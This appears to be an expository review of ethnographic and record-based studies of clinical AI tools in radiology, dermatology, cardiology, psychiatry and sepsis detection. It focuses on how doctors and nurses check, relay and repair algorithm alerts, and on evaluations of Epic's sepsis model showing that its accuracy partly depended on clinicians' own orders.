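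The table suggests that the software was more useful when it addressed what the radiologists were most unsure about. In the lung department, the radiologists worried most about finding abnormalities, and the software helped them do that. The breast radiologists worried more about whether an abnormality was malignant. Their software marked areas it had classified as malignant but didn't explain why, so it mainly gave them more areas to judge. One of them, Dr B, said that it detected tiny flecks of calcium better than she could, but added that many of these were "neither here nor there".

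Three departments are too few to show which of these factors mattered most, because the breast radiologists had less time, a different kind of image and a tool they thought was worse than they were. Comparing breast departments with different workloads would help separate the effect of time pressure from that of the other factors. Lebovitz and colleagues offer the factors as suggestions for later research, and hospitals should probably treat them that way.

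They also found that the software added time in every department. Radiologists normally ask a colleague for a second opinion only when they are in serious doubt. The software gave one on every case, even simple ones, and radiologists then had to resolve or dismiss any disagreement. Vendors tend to sell these tools as time-savers, but a manager who shortens the time per scan for that reason would remove one of the conditions that may have contributed to the lung department's success.

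Hospitals may also buy such software for reasons that have little to do with whether doctors find it useful. According to Lebovitz and colleagues, the US government required insurers in 2003 to pay for the use of AI tools in breast screening, and breast imaging centres then bought them widely. By 2019, Dr K at Urbanside described her AI tool as "just another step for me to do".

### A result that nobody could check

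Van Voorst describes two workplaces that differed even more than the departments at Urbanside. In the first, Dutch dermatologists used software that estimated the risk of skin cancer from a photograph of a mole. Its developers had told her that it gave doctors clear guidance through numbers and colours, so she asked one dermatologist what percentage meant he should act. He said it did not work like that. He said he treated an extremely high number as an alarm, and his work began with checking whether the alarm was valid.

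The dermatologists knew from pilot studies that the software rarely missed a cancer but often raised false alarms. One dermatologist, looking at a mole with a high score, zoomed in on the photograph and said that something was off. He wanted to see the patient in person before doing anything else.

Van Voorst emphasises gut feeling because the doctor could not say what was wrong. But his intuition only told him to look further, and seeing the patient would give him evidence that the photograph did not contain. The lung radiologists did something similar. This is also a check on alarms, while the cancers that the software misses are among the low scores. Van Voorst quotes a clinician in Israel who sometimes assumed that the result was correct "without any doubts".

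The second workplace was the Estonian laboratory whose algorithm was partly funded by a drug company. The software searched large sets of blood-sample data for patterns linked to rare diseases, such as a higher rate of a disease in one ethnic group. Staff said that AI was there to support them and should never work on its own, but they also said it was completely reliable. When van Voorst asked whether it ever made mistakes, the head of the department replied, "That is impossible", then laughed and advised van Voorst never to trust humans.

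None of the staff van Voorst interviewed knew exactly how much data the developer had trained the algorithm on, or how it reached its predictions. They had never caught it making an error, but they had no obvious way to catch one. No human had ever done the same job, so they could not compare its results with a doctor's, and they rarely saw patients. In the meetings and coffee breaks van Voorst attended, people treated the results as facts they could base a grant application or an article on. When van Voorst asked one researcher whether somebody should oversee the algorithm, the researcher wondered how anyone could, since she herself had no idea what it did.

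Van Voorst gives a vivid account of people who were supposed to oversee a system and could not, but it is much weaker as evidence that anything went wrong. She does not claim that the algorithm made errors. Most of her evidence is what people told her, and checks could have taken place outside the one short meeting about results that she attended. For example, if a pattern in the blood data became the starting point for a new study, that study might have shown the pattern to be false. Staff who did not mention checking may have left it to a later stage, or may not have thought about it.

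She also says that the two cases are not a fair comparison, because the laboratory staff, unlike the dermatologists, worked with numbers rather than patients. The Estonian researchers were looking for patterns across a population, not deciding whether to remove a particular person's mole. The contrast can't show that Dutch doctors are more critical than Estonian ones, or that the dermatologists' software was easier to understand. But it fits what happened at Urbanside, where doctors questioned a result most thoroughly when they had other evidence to compare it with.

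### Collaborative tinkering and the hybrid decision-maker

Van Voorst draws a larger conclusion from her fieldwork, starting from the idea of "tinkering", which the philosopher Annemarie Mol and the anthropologist Jeannette Pols developed in studies of care. Tinkering means constantly trying small changes to find out what suits a particular patient. Pols watched Dutch nurses who had started monitoring chronically ill patients remotely. Some feared they would neglect patients they no longer visited, but they contacted patients more often because they worried about what the data might not show. Pols called their new alertness a "mechanical sixth sense".

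Van Voorst defines "collaborative tinkering" as a process in which the doctor and the algorithm both adjust. If a doctor calls in a patient because of a high score and finds the patient healthy, she may trust the next high score a little less. Her feedback then goes into the system and alters its later results. One cardiologist's software marked in red the patients she should telephone that morning. She told van Voorst that she would not necessarily call them, and that she and her "digital colleague" would "negotiate" until they reached a sound decision.

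Van Voorst concludes that such decisions belong to a "hybrid" unit of human and machine. She argues that each would probably have decided differently alone, and that it is very hard to say afterwards which of them made the decision.

Part of this claim is well supported. Dr T's final diagnosis included two nodules that he would have left out without the software and excluded one that the software had marked, so neither would have produced that diagnosis alone. A decision can be joint in this sense without the algorithm adapting.

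The claim that doctors and algorithms both adapt is harder to support. According to Lebovitz and colleagues, US rules did not allow an approved clinical AI system to keep learning while in use. A vendor needed further approval to release a new version. The software at Urbanside did not change during the study, so only the radiologists were adapting. The systems that van Voorst studied may have worked differently, but she cites no version history that would show it.

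She also points to how doctors spoke. They called the software a "thinking buddy" or a "sparring partner", and told the screen that they did not believe it. At Urbanside, Dr K wondered aloud what her software was "thinking" and then disregarded it. But people also talk to printers, so this way of speaking is poor evidence of how much a tool contributes to doctors' decisions, though it may show how they feel about it.

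How the hospital arranges the work partly determines whether anyone can separate the doctor's contribution from the software's. At Urbanside the doctor reached a judgment first, then saw the software's result, and the report came last, so an observer could often see what each had contributed. For the cardiologist with the red list, the software had sorted the patients before she thought about any of them.

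Even at Urbanside, the separation may not have been complete. A radiologist who has used the same software for years may read scans differently because of it, and her "first" opinion would then not be wholly her own. The hybrid idea is most persuasive over years of use, but ten months of observation at Urbanside and a visit of several weeks to Estonia were too short to test it.

### What the cardiologist knew and the algorithm did not

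Danish cardiologists had a tool that gave some explanation of its results. Gjødsbøl and Svendsen (2026) studied it in *Personlige prognoser* ("Personal prognoses"), under the pseudonym CARDIA-IHD. The algorithm estimates the chance that a patient admitted as an emergency with ischaemic heart disease, usually a heart attack, will be alive in a year. Its developers trained it on the records of almost 40,000 patients and tested it on 8,287 others in Iceland, where it predicted survival more accurately than the best-known existing score.

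Hospitals in eastern Denmark introduced the algorithm in autumn 2023 as part of a randomised trial. About ten minutes after an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, the record system predicts the patient's survival. Doctors see the prediction only in randomly selected cases. The screen places the patient in one of five classes, from green for the best predicted survival to red for the worst. It also lists up to ten "explanatory factors" but does not recommend a treatment.

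Gjødsbøl followed five cardiologists for about 55 hours over eight days, spending most of that time with one whom the paper calls Hans. One of his patients, Peter, was in his fifties and had suffered a heart attack followed by several cardiac arrests in the ambulance. The algorithm put Peter in the class with the best chance of survival. Hans was not surprised. He said the result was nonsense because the algorithm had no data on the cardiac arrests, and he judged Peter's prospects to be worse than average. Either nobody had recorded the arrests under the right code, or the algorithm had not retrieved that code.

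A cardiologist at another hospital told Gjødsbøl about a Romanian patient who arrived in cardiogenic shock, a life-threatening condition in which the heart pumps too little blood. The patient had no history in the Danish health system, so the algorithm had very little data and again predicted the best survival. The cardiologist said it would take only a few errors like this for doctors to lose faith in the algorithm and stop wanting to use it.

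Gjødsbøl and Svendsen argue that doctors now have the added task of knowing what information the algorithm lacks. Hans managed this easily with Peter, whose condition clearly didn't match a green label. A missing diagnosis from ten years earlier would be much harder to spot. Fieldworkers are also far more likely to hear about the errors that doctors notice, since an error that everyone overlooks looks like an ordinary decision. We therefore can't estimate how many errors doctors miss from two stories in which they corrected the algorithm.

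The explanations also caused problems. Anders, aged 72, had diabetes, severe heart disease and an amputated leg, and Hans agreed with the algorithm's result, which placed Anders's outlook among the worst. But the screen listed type 1 diabetes as lowering his chance of survival, and retinal damage and "other forms of diabetes" as raising it. For another patient, the factors listed as lowering the chance of survival included normal blood sugar and no known shoulder trouble.

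These factors are statistical associations, and a note on the screen warns that some may seem illogical. Hans understood this and could guess at the reasons, but he worried that such lists would put his colleagues off. One colleague said at a morning meeting that the factors might make sense statistically but made no sense clinically.

Lebovitz and colleagues had hoped that explanations would make it easier for doctors to question a result. The bone-age software could have mapped the areas of the X-ray that most influenced its estimate, but Urbanside had not installed that feature. The map might have answered Dr D's question about which bones the software used. The Danish lists showed which entries in the record had influenced the prediction, but the doctors wanted to know what they could treat. Gjødsbøl and Svendsen say that cardiologists tended to read the factors as causes, but their examples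 include doctors who were baffled by the factors and none who chose a treatment because of them.

Another difficulty was that the prediction concerned the following year, so it had little bearing on Hans's immediate work. Arne, aged 65, was waiting in Hans's ward for a procedure to restore the blood supply to his heart, and Hans told him that they would take one day at a time. Hans's job was to keep Arne alive through the operation and the first days after it, then send him back to his local hospital and free the bed. The developers hoped the prediction would influence decisions such as the dose of a drug or the amount of follow-up, but the local hospital makes some of those decisions. Gjødsbøl visited other hospitals only occasionally, so the study provides little evidence about whether doctors there found the prediction more useful.

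All of the cardiologists she spoke to were enthusiastic about AI, as the radiologists at Urbanside had been, but enthusiasm did not ensure in either place that doctors could use the result. Hans also knew the algorithm unusually well. Gjødsbøl and Svendsen belonged to the research project that developed it, which gave them access but may have led them to a doctor who was better prepared than most. The trial will compare readmissions and one-year survival between patients whose doctors saw the prediction and patients whose doctors did not. Its results had not been reported when the paper came out in June 2026. The fieldwork offers some plausible reasons why the trial might find no benefit.

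### Putting doubt back into a violence score

The doctors in these studies mostly asked whether a result was correct, but nurses in two Dutch psychiatric clinics also objected to what a result prompted them to do. Carboni, Wehrens and colleagues (2024), in *Doubt or punish*, studied a pilot of an algorithm that predicted which patients would become violent. Staff in such clinics can isolate or sedate a patient to prevent violence, so a patient who is wrongly flagged may lose their freedom for a time.

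According to Carboni's doctoral thesis, *Broken glass in the clinic* (2024), the algorithm searched the nurses' own reports in the electronic record for terms associated with later violence. It gave each patient a risk score so that staff could see who needed attention that day. The pilot lasted three months. One of the clinics received all the involuntary admissions in its area, including people the police had brought in.

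The nurses already scored risk with the Brøset Violence Checklist, on which they rate behaviour that may precede violence. Carboni and colleagues found that nurses treated such signs with doubt and looked for other explanations of the behaviour, so as not to punish a patient unnecessarily. Because the nurses filled in the checklist themselves, their scores could reflect that doubt.

The algorithm was meant to flag patients before a nurse had noticed any warning sign, which Carboni and colleagues call pre-emption. In the thesis's example, giving more sedation to a patient who has been raising his voice is precaution, whereas sedating a patient because an algorithm flagged him would be pre-emption. The nurses refused to work this way, and during the pilot they used the scores only to try to bring doubt back into them.

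There are also statistical grounds for doubt. In *Machine Learning Approach to Inpatient Violence Risk Assessment*, Menger, Spruit and colleagues (2019) tested models of this general kind on clinical notes from two Dutch psychiatric institutions. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen violent case higher than a randomly chosen non-violent one, where 0.5 is chance. The models reached about 0.80 at one institution and 0.76 at the other, but did significantly worse on notes from a site they had not been trained on. A score based on nurses' notes may also just repeat a worry that a nurse has already written down.

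Van Voorst regards these nurses as an encouraging example of tinkering, in which staff feed their experience back into the AI. Carboni and colleagues are less hopeful, arguing that professionals can hardly include pre-emption in their decisions without also taking on a punitive attitude. On that view, the nurses were resisting the algorithm more than collaborating with it. Van Voorst herself points out that the study does not establish whether the nurses succeeded. A nurse who doubts a high score may spare a patient an unnecessary night in an isolation cell, but a colleague or another patient may get hurt if the doubt is mistaken.

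## Field observation of the staff around an alert

The radiologists at Urbanside saw the software's result and wrote the report themselves. An alert in an emergency department often involves more people. At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, a sepsis alert first reaches a nurse elsewhere in the building, who decides when to call the patient's doctor and what to say.

Duke's system, Sepsis Watch, went live in November 2018, according to Experientia's *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*. Its developers trained it on about 42,000 hospital stays. Every hour, it uses the latest test results, vital signs and medication records to estimate how likely each emergency patient is to develop sepsis within the next four hours.

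### From a coloured card to treatment

The nurses who watch the system belong to the rapid response team, whose usual job is to help when a patient suddenly gets worse. A tablet shows them a card for each patient in the emergency department. Yellow, orange and red cards mean low, medium and high risk, and a black card means the patient already meets the hospital's criteria for sepsis. For a red or black card, the nurse reads the patient's record and calls the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge.

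Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, quote one nurse's example of such a call. The nurse says that a patient, Mr Wallace, has come up as high risk and arrived with a cough, and notes that the doctor has already ordered antibiotics and a blood test. The nurse then asks whether the doctor is thinking of sepsis.

The doctor can agree, rule sepsis out or ask the nurse to keep watching. If the doctor agrees, the emergency team orders the sepsis "bundle", a standard set of tests and treatments. The nurse monitors the record and contacts the department again if the team hasn't completed an item. The doctor also has to pass the message on to the junior doctors and bedside nurses. One doctor told the researchers that tracking them all down would be a burden, because everyone moves around the department separately.

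Sandhu and colleagues interviewed eight rapid response nurses and seven emergency doctors between January and April 2019. Leaders of the two groups sent the invitations, and participation was voluntary. Three of the nurses and one of the doctors had helped design Sepsis Watch, and the research team had developed the model. The nurses were clearly more positive about the system than the doctors. Their larger role in designing it may be one reason, and the project team had also given them figures on its success.

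### Choosing when to call

The nurses worked out much of how to handle the calls themselves. They often covered several patients from one area of the department in a single call, and they avoided calling just before a shift change. Some began by asking whether it was a good time. Others mentioned a detail from the record early on to show that they had read it.

Nurses also sometimes postponed calls to wait for more results, because they felt uncomfortable calling about a patient whose record was nearly empty. Waiting could make the call more convincing, but it used up some of the warning time. When they did call, the doctor might be busy resuscitating someone, and one nurse spoke of waiting an hour or two to get through. Sepsis Watch predicts sepsis only up to four hours ahead, so a two-hour wait takes up half of the longest warning it can give.

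Emergency doctors had mixed feelings about the calls. They said a person on the telephone got their attention immediately, but they tended to ignore pop-up alerts. One compared the nurse to an air traffic controller who gathers information and passes it to the right people. Another said every call disrupted the work, and a call with no new information was even less helpful.

One doctor had noticed that ordering blood cultures, which test for infection in the blood, seemed to prompt a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. The doctor had ordered the test because they already suspected infection, so the alert partly reflected that suspicion. But the doctor had not been worried enough to start the full bundle, so a second opinion could still be useful. Duke later stopped requiring nurses to call when a doctor had clearly ruled out sepsis or begun treatment.

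Doctors sometimes asked why the system had flagged a patient who did not look septic. The nurses could not tell them, because Sepsis Watch gives no reasons for its scores. One nurse described having only the colour the model had assigned and working from there. The nurses could describe what they had found in the record, such as an abnormal test result or a worrying note, but a hurried doctor could easily mistake the nurse's own case for sepsis for the model's reasoning. Another nurse thought the doctors had missed the purpose of the system, which was to act before the patient became unstable. They saw stable vital signs and held off treatment.

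Nurses knew they could press a doctor who disagreed only so far. One said that the doctor knew the patient, while the nurse was looking at a computer screen. Another said that telling an unfamiliar doctor to start antibiotics would be badly received. A nurse who gives way can remind a doctor about sepsis but can do little to correct a wrong decision. One doctor also recalled at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch.

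### Repair work

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish began studying Sepsis Watch before its launch. Her conference paper *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (2018) draws on about 20 hours of interviews with technologists, clinicians and administrators, and about 15 hours of observation in the hospital. She collaborated with the team building the system, and one of the team's leaders commented on a draft.

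The team leaders told her that doctors would use the system only if they trusted it, and nobody knew how to make sure they would. This was difficult partly because people wanted different kinds of evidence. Hospital managers responded to statistics, while front-line clinicians were more convinced by individual cases in which they could recognise an oversight they might have made themselves. Several doctors advised against using the term "AI" with colleagues and preferred "predictive analytics".

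In *Repairing Innovation*, their 2020 report for the research institute Data & Society, Elish and Watkins describe what the nurses did after the launch as "repair work". They say a new system breaks existing arrangements among the staff, and somebody has to mend these before the technology can work as intended. A PS News article (2023) on their two-year study gives the relationship between doctors and nurses as a major example. Attending physicians are usually in charge of evaluating patients, but with Sepsis Watch a nurse called them about a possible diagnosis. Elish and Watkins say that the nurses managed this with a good deal of tact and emotional effort, and that such work is often hidden and undervalued.

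The interviews by Sandhu and colleagues support the first part of this argument. The nurses made an awkward arrangement tolerable by grouping the calls and taking care not to contradict doctors. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, a talk with two of the Duke staff involved, adds that the nurses used what they knew of the team's schedules.

However, the nurses interviewed did not seem to feel undervalued. They took pride in the new role, and one preferred it to turning and cleaning patients on the unit. The sample may have missed nurses who disliked the role, since participation was voluntary and several interviewees had helped to create it. One nurse recommended that hospitals recruit people who want the role rather than make it compulsory.

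The repair also took substantial resources. The Duke team reported that staff time was the largest resource it needed to introduce Sepsis Watch. Walker (2024) describes repair work as often "unplanned for" in a presentation on a US government health technology site. In *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, a press article about the report, Elish predicts that projects will fail if all the resources go to the technology.

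*The Darker Qualities of Repair* examines how doctors coped with Apotti, a Finnish data platform that is not an AI tool, and concludes that repairs can deepen tensions in an organisation and also hide them. Something similar could happen with a sepsis alert. If nurses quietly held back alerts they expected doctors to reject, the doctors would complain less, and the developers would have less reason to correct the model.

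### A partner that few users understood

TREWS, a sepsis system developed at Johns Hopkins University, works directly with the clinician treating the patient rather than through a nurse. After an alert, it prompts the clinician to confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information arrives.

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses at a 285-bed non-teaching hospital in the north-eastern United States. All had used TREWS for at least six months. The researchers chose them from clinicians who answered a request and were available, so people who ignored the system were probably less likely to take part. The research team included the system's developers, so some interviewees may have been more polite about the system.

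Most of the clinicians said TREWS supported their own judgment, and doctors and nurses called it a "second pair of eyes". Henry and colleagues describe the relationship as a partnership. Everyone preferred TREWS to the hospital's previous sepsis alert, which had kept prompting one doctor to repeat a blood test even after the doctor had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis.

Clinicians' trust in TREWS came mainly from watching how it behaved with different patients. They also relied on recommendations from colleagues, published studies and conversations with the team that had installed it. None of them fully understood the model. Some thought it checked each measurement against a fixed limit, as the old alert had done, when it actually combined many measurements into a score learned from past cases. The alert page marked the most important measurements with a star, but clinicians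 had little time to explore such features.

Henry and colleagues conclude that this limited understanding did not stop people from using the system. That is believable, but a clinician can use a system regularly without knowing when it is likely to be wrong. The interviews cannot show whether the clinicians were right to trust the system or whether patients did better. The developers examined patient outcomes separately, using hospital records.

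The doctors also said that an alert might make them think of another diagnosis but did not sway them. This is a fine distinction, since the physicians in the study by Sivaraman and colleagues often considered diuretics only after seeing them on a screen, and interviews are a poor way to detect that kind of influence. Several TREWS users did worry about over-reliance in general. One had seen people follow a tool's directions and stop assessing the patient.

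The timing of the alerts may explain part of the difference between the two hospitals. After feedback from clinicians, the TREWS team made the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert, so a doctor who went to the bedside could usually find something wrong. Sepsis Watch gave earlier warnings, and some of its patients still looked well when the nurse called. Waiting probably made the TREWS alerts easier to believe but lost some of the time that an early warning is supposed to gain.

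TREWS also had supporting staff, who helped clinicians use the system but did not act as intermediaries between the alert and the doctor. For the first few months, the installation team ran the system only in the emergency department while they refined it. They went to staff meetings, met individual users on request and set up a button for questions. A log of TREWS alerts would contain almost none of this work.

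### The nurse behind a heart-failure list

In one US health system, a nurse coordinator acts as an intermediary between an algorithm and the patients' doctors, much as the Duke nurses do. The algorithm regularly lists patients whose heart failure may be advanced. The nurse reads each patient's notes, which may be in more than one record system, and decides who should see a specialist. The nurse then finds out which doctor is currently treating the patient, explains the risk to that doctor and arranges an appointment if the doctor agrees to refer. The hospital considered automating more of this work but could not for legal and compliance reasons.

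Clinical staff also did much of the testing of the algorithm. A cardiology fellow classified a set of patients by hand so that the developers could compare the algorithm's results with a doctor's. After the launch, the nurse recorded a classification for each patient, which the team used to keep measuring the algorithm's accuracy.

The nurse also handled cases that the algorithm had got wrong. In one, it counted a patient's five hospital admissions as a sign of advanced disease. The nurse could see that COVID-19 had caused the admissions and that the patient had since recovered, so no referral was necessary.

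The nurse therefore corrects the algorithm and supplies the standard for judging it. If the nurse classifies only patients on the list, the team will learn nothing about those the algorithm left off. People who took part in research on the tool wrote the published description of this work. They argue that hospitals should document and value such work, but they do not say how many hours it took or how often the nurse corrected the list.

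### Preparing a Danish hospital for Apollo

Some of the work on a tool comes years before doctors use it routinely. *Before Deployment* (Nielsen, Børsen and Knudsen, 2026) followed a Danish hospital that treats stroke patients as it prepared for Apollo, a tool that analyses brain MRI images during the scan and flags patients who may need urgent attention. Between 2019 and 2024, Nielsen spent about 60 hours observing meetings, clinical work and test sessions. She also held six interviews and took part in three workshops.

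For part of that time, Nielsen was a project manager at Cerebriu, the company behind Apollo. The job gave her access to the company and the hospital, and she acknowledges that it could have affected what people told her and how she interpreted it.

At the start of the first on-site pilot, in January 2022, staff sent eleven patients' scans to Apollo, and it finished none of them within an hour. The team found that one type of image, essential for detecting stroke, did not transfer properly when someone uploaded a scan by hand. Automatic transfer solved the problem. Everyone in the pilot was watching for results and noticed that they were missing, but a doctor on a busy ward might take a missing flag to mean that Apollo had found nothing urgent.

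Once the scans were getting through, the discussion turned to the screen. The radiologist wanted Apollo on a separate monitor so that it would not disturb the usual arrangement of images. Its red markings were stressful, and some cases stayed flagged after the radiologist had reviewed them. The radiologist thought the flags might help on a busy shift, but not when only one or two brain scans were waiting.

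An urgent flag would also reach a department where staff argue about urgency all day. Radiographers, who operate the scanners, told Nielsen that everyone described their own patient as urgent. The radiographers had to decide the order of scans, taking account of the scanner, the staff and how easily each patient could be moved. One patient with a suspected stroke slipped down the queue because of a wrong label in the booking system, until a neurologist telephoned. Apollo could not have helped that patient, because it produces nothing until a scan has started.

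At a planning workshop in 2023, a radiographer asked who would "carry" it if a neurologist acted on one of Apollo's flags and the flag was wrong. A senior neurologist replied that the decision stayed with the doctor. Emergency doctors at Duke had a similar worry when Sepsis Watch was new, and some asked the nurses whether the calls could expose them to a lawsuit. They feared becoming what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. The neurologist's answer also left open who was supposed to notice a flag.

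Nielsen and colleagues describe the hospital as still preparing for possible routine use, so their study can show how much had to be arranged beforehand, but not whether Apollo improved care.

### Doctors who work with the vendor

*The Medical Tech Facilitator* (van Voorst, 2024) describes another kind of intermediary in Dutch hospitals, doctors who test and promote a technology company's products alongside their hospital work. The term is van Voorst's own and not a hospital job title. She did fieldwork in 2021 and 2022 and interviewed 30 medical experts, again using snowball recruitment.

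A doctor whom van Voorst calls M. earned an hourly fee from a start-up for testing its health app. He also advised the company and joined its sales meetings with insurers. While officially on sabbatical, he spent a year abroad exploring a new market for it. His hospital had approved the arrangement. Another doctor, W., took no salary from the company whose cancer-detection algorithm she was studying, but it paid for two doctoral researchers on her team. When two members of staff sat down near her in the canteen, W. asked van Voorst to continue the interview somewhere more private.

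Van Voorst does not think these doctors acted mainly for money. M., whose patients had to wait at least eight months for a first appointment, believed the app might eventually shorten the queue. Several of the doctors put their earnings back into their departments.

Van Voorst is more troubled by their lack of technical knowledge. M. was supposed to help develop the algorithm but found that he did not know enough. He said that it gave many false alarms, which he expected the developers to fix. One programmer's company presented doctors as advisers on its website, but the programmer told van Voorst that they had nothing to do with development.

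Van Voorst warns that patients could be harmed, but she does not report a case of it. She also says that nobody can estimate how many such doctors there are. But her findings make the TREWS interviews less reassuring. Clinicians in those interviews trusted a system partly because a colleague had recommended it, and that colleague may understand the model no better than they do and may be receiving money from its maker.

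### When nobody handles the alert

None of these studies removed the supporting staff, so the evidence on how much they matter is indirect. Duke previously used a simpler early-warning score that alerted the patient's own nurse, and according to *The Stakes of Uncertainty*, nurses dismissed 63.4% of those alerts. That score was also less precise than Sepsis Watch, so we can't determine from this figure how much difference the rapid response nurses made.

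Henry and colleagues note that most such systems either get responses to only 6–45% of their alerts or need dedicated staff. TREWS appears to be an exception. Across five hospitals, clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of its alerts without a separate team to telephone them, though for only 53% within an hour. Hospitals may therefore not need a Sepsis Watch nurse if the alerts are selective and clinicians can check them at the bedside. Doing without such staff is harder with the heart-failure list, because it can't affect care until somebody contacts the patient's doctor.

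A hospital that wants to copy one of these systems should find out who did this work and for how many hours. A project leader at Duke told Elish that moving Sepsis Watch to another hospital would require new tests of the model. The new hospital would also need nurses with time to read the records and emergency doctors willing to take their calls.

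## What hospital records show about deployed systems

An emergency doctor at Duke noticed that ordering a blood culture seemed to trigger a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. An observer on the ward could collect a few more such reports, but researchers can use hospital records to test the idea on tens of thousands of patients, because the records store the time of every order and score. The records can also show how often staff answer alerts and what happened to the patients. But nobody randomly assigned patients to get a quick response or scans to be read with AI, so comparisons between groups need care.

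### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Epic Systems sells electronic record software to more than half of US hospitals, and its sepsis model runs inside that software. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays.

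The model gave each patient a new score every 15 minutes, and a score of 6 or more out of 100 counted as an alert. Patients reached that score in 6,971 stays, or 18% of all stays. The patient had sepsis in only 843 of those stays, a positive predictive value of 12%. The model missed the other 1,709 stays with sepsis, so its sensitivity was 33%.

Epic's sepsis prediction tool had an area under the curve of 0.63, which is the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong, but said its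 definition was not the one that matters to patients.

Clinicians had promptly given antibiotics to 660 of the 843 septic patients the model flagged, but the other 183 had not received them in good time. The model flagged about 38 patients, including those without sepsis, for each septic patient whose treatment was late. The records do not show whether an alert would have sped up that treatment.

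### When the score repeats the clinician's suspicion

The first version of the model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. A doctor who suspects an infection orders a blood culture and perhaps antibiotics, and the orders go into the record. The model then raises the patient's score based on that record. If the score passes the threshold, the doctor receives an alert about a patient they were already worried about, and that alert counts as a success in a test on stored records.

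Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy came from such late scores. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital between 2018 and 2020, a period that overlaps with the earlier study, and sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them. They looked for four signs that a clinician might suspect sepsis: an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture, or a lactate test, which helps show how badly sepsis is affecting the body. For 85% of the septic patients, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

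The researchers then scored the model three times, each time discarding more of the later predictions.

| Predictions counted | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A coin toss would score 0.5, so the model did no better than chance in the period when a warning would have been most useful. When the researchers excluded only the predictions made after a blood culture order, the score was 0.53.

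Later accounts have misreported these numbers. Mirugwe (2026) writes in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, falling to 63% before clinicians suspected sepsis and to 53% before a blood culture. All three figures are areas under the curve, not shares of patients. At Michigan's alert threshold, the model flagged 79% of septic patients when all predictions were included and 20% when only those before the first order were. Kamran and colleagues' paper gives the middle figure as 0.62, not 0.63, and it includes predictions made after clinicians had begun to act. The commentary omits the figure that excludes those predictions, which is 0.47. The confusion may have started with the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, a press account that gives the results as percentages of patients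 correctly identified.

Borrowed suspicion may explain less of the drop than the press account suggests. Predicting earlier is harder for any model because the record contains less. The septic patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of suspicion, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but no orders. Its area under the curve fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. More than half of Epic's drop might therefore have occurred without any borrowing, although nursing scores can also reflect a nurse's suspicion.

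The cause makes little difference to a clinician, because a score that is low until someone orders a test does not protect a patient whose condition nobody suspects. The score can also seem to confirm a hunch. A doctor who orders a culture on a vague worry and then sees the score rise may treat it as a second opinion, even though the order itself caused part of the rise.

The first version also did badly outside Michigan. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

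### The version in use now

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, but many hospitals kept the first. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The older results are therefore still relevant.

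Version 2 replaces a weighted sum with a large set of decision trees, and each hospital system can train it on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on the same 227,091 hospital visits in four US hospital systems, including Michigan. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the area under the curve for version 2 was 0.80 to 0.90. Among the septic patients it caught, the typical warning came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the hospital system.

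That is a large improvement, but the hospitals were showing staff the alerts during the study, and the researchers counted sepsis only in patients who had a culture and antibiotics. An alert could lead a doctor to order both, and the patient could then count as a case the alert had predicted. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the share of patients with sepsis stayed level after the switch and that all four systems had already been using alerts from version 1.

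A silent test avoids the problem. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 in the background for 198,494 visits to nine Mass General Brigham hospitals. The model's area under the curve was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis it was trained on, and did not fall when they removed predictions made after clinicians ordered blood cultures or antibiotics.

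Dutta and colleagues conclude that the model did not perform significantly worse before clinicians recognised sepsis, but the area under the curve was lower, at 0.75, before the first lactate order. Lactate was the most common first sign of suspicion in the Michigan study, so this exception deserves more attention than it gets in the paper. Another accuracy measure, which depends on how common sepsis is, rose with this cut-off. This suggests that the cut-off also changed which patients were compared, which may explain some of the fall. Version 2 still uses records of medication and procedures, so clinicians' actions can influence its score, but it appears to depend on them much less.

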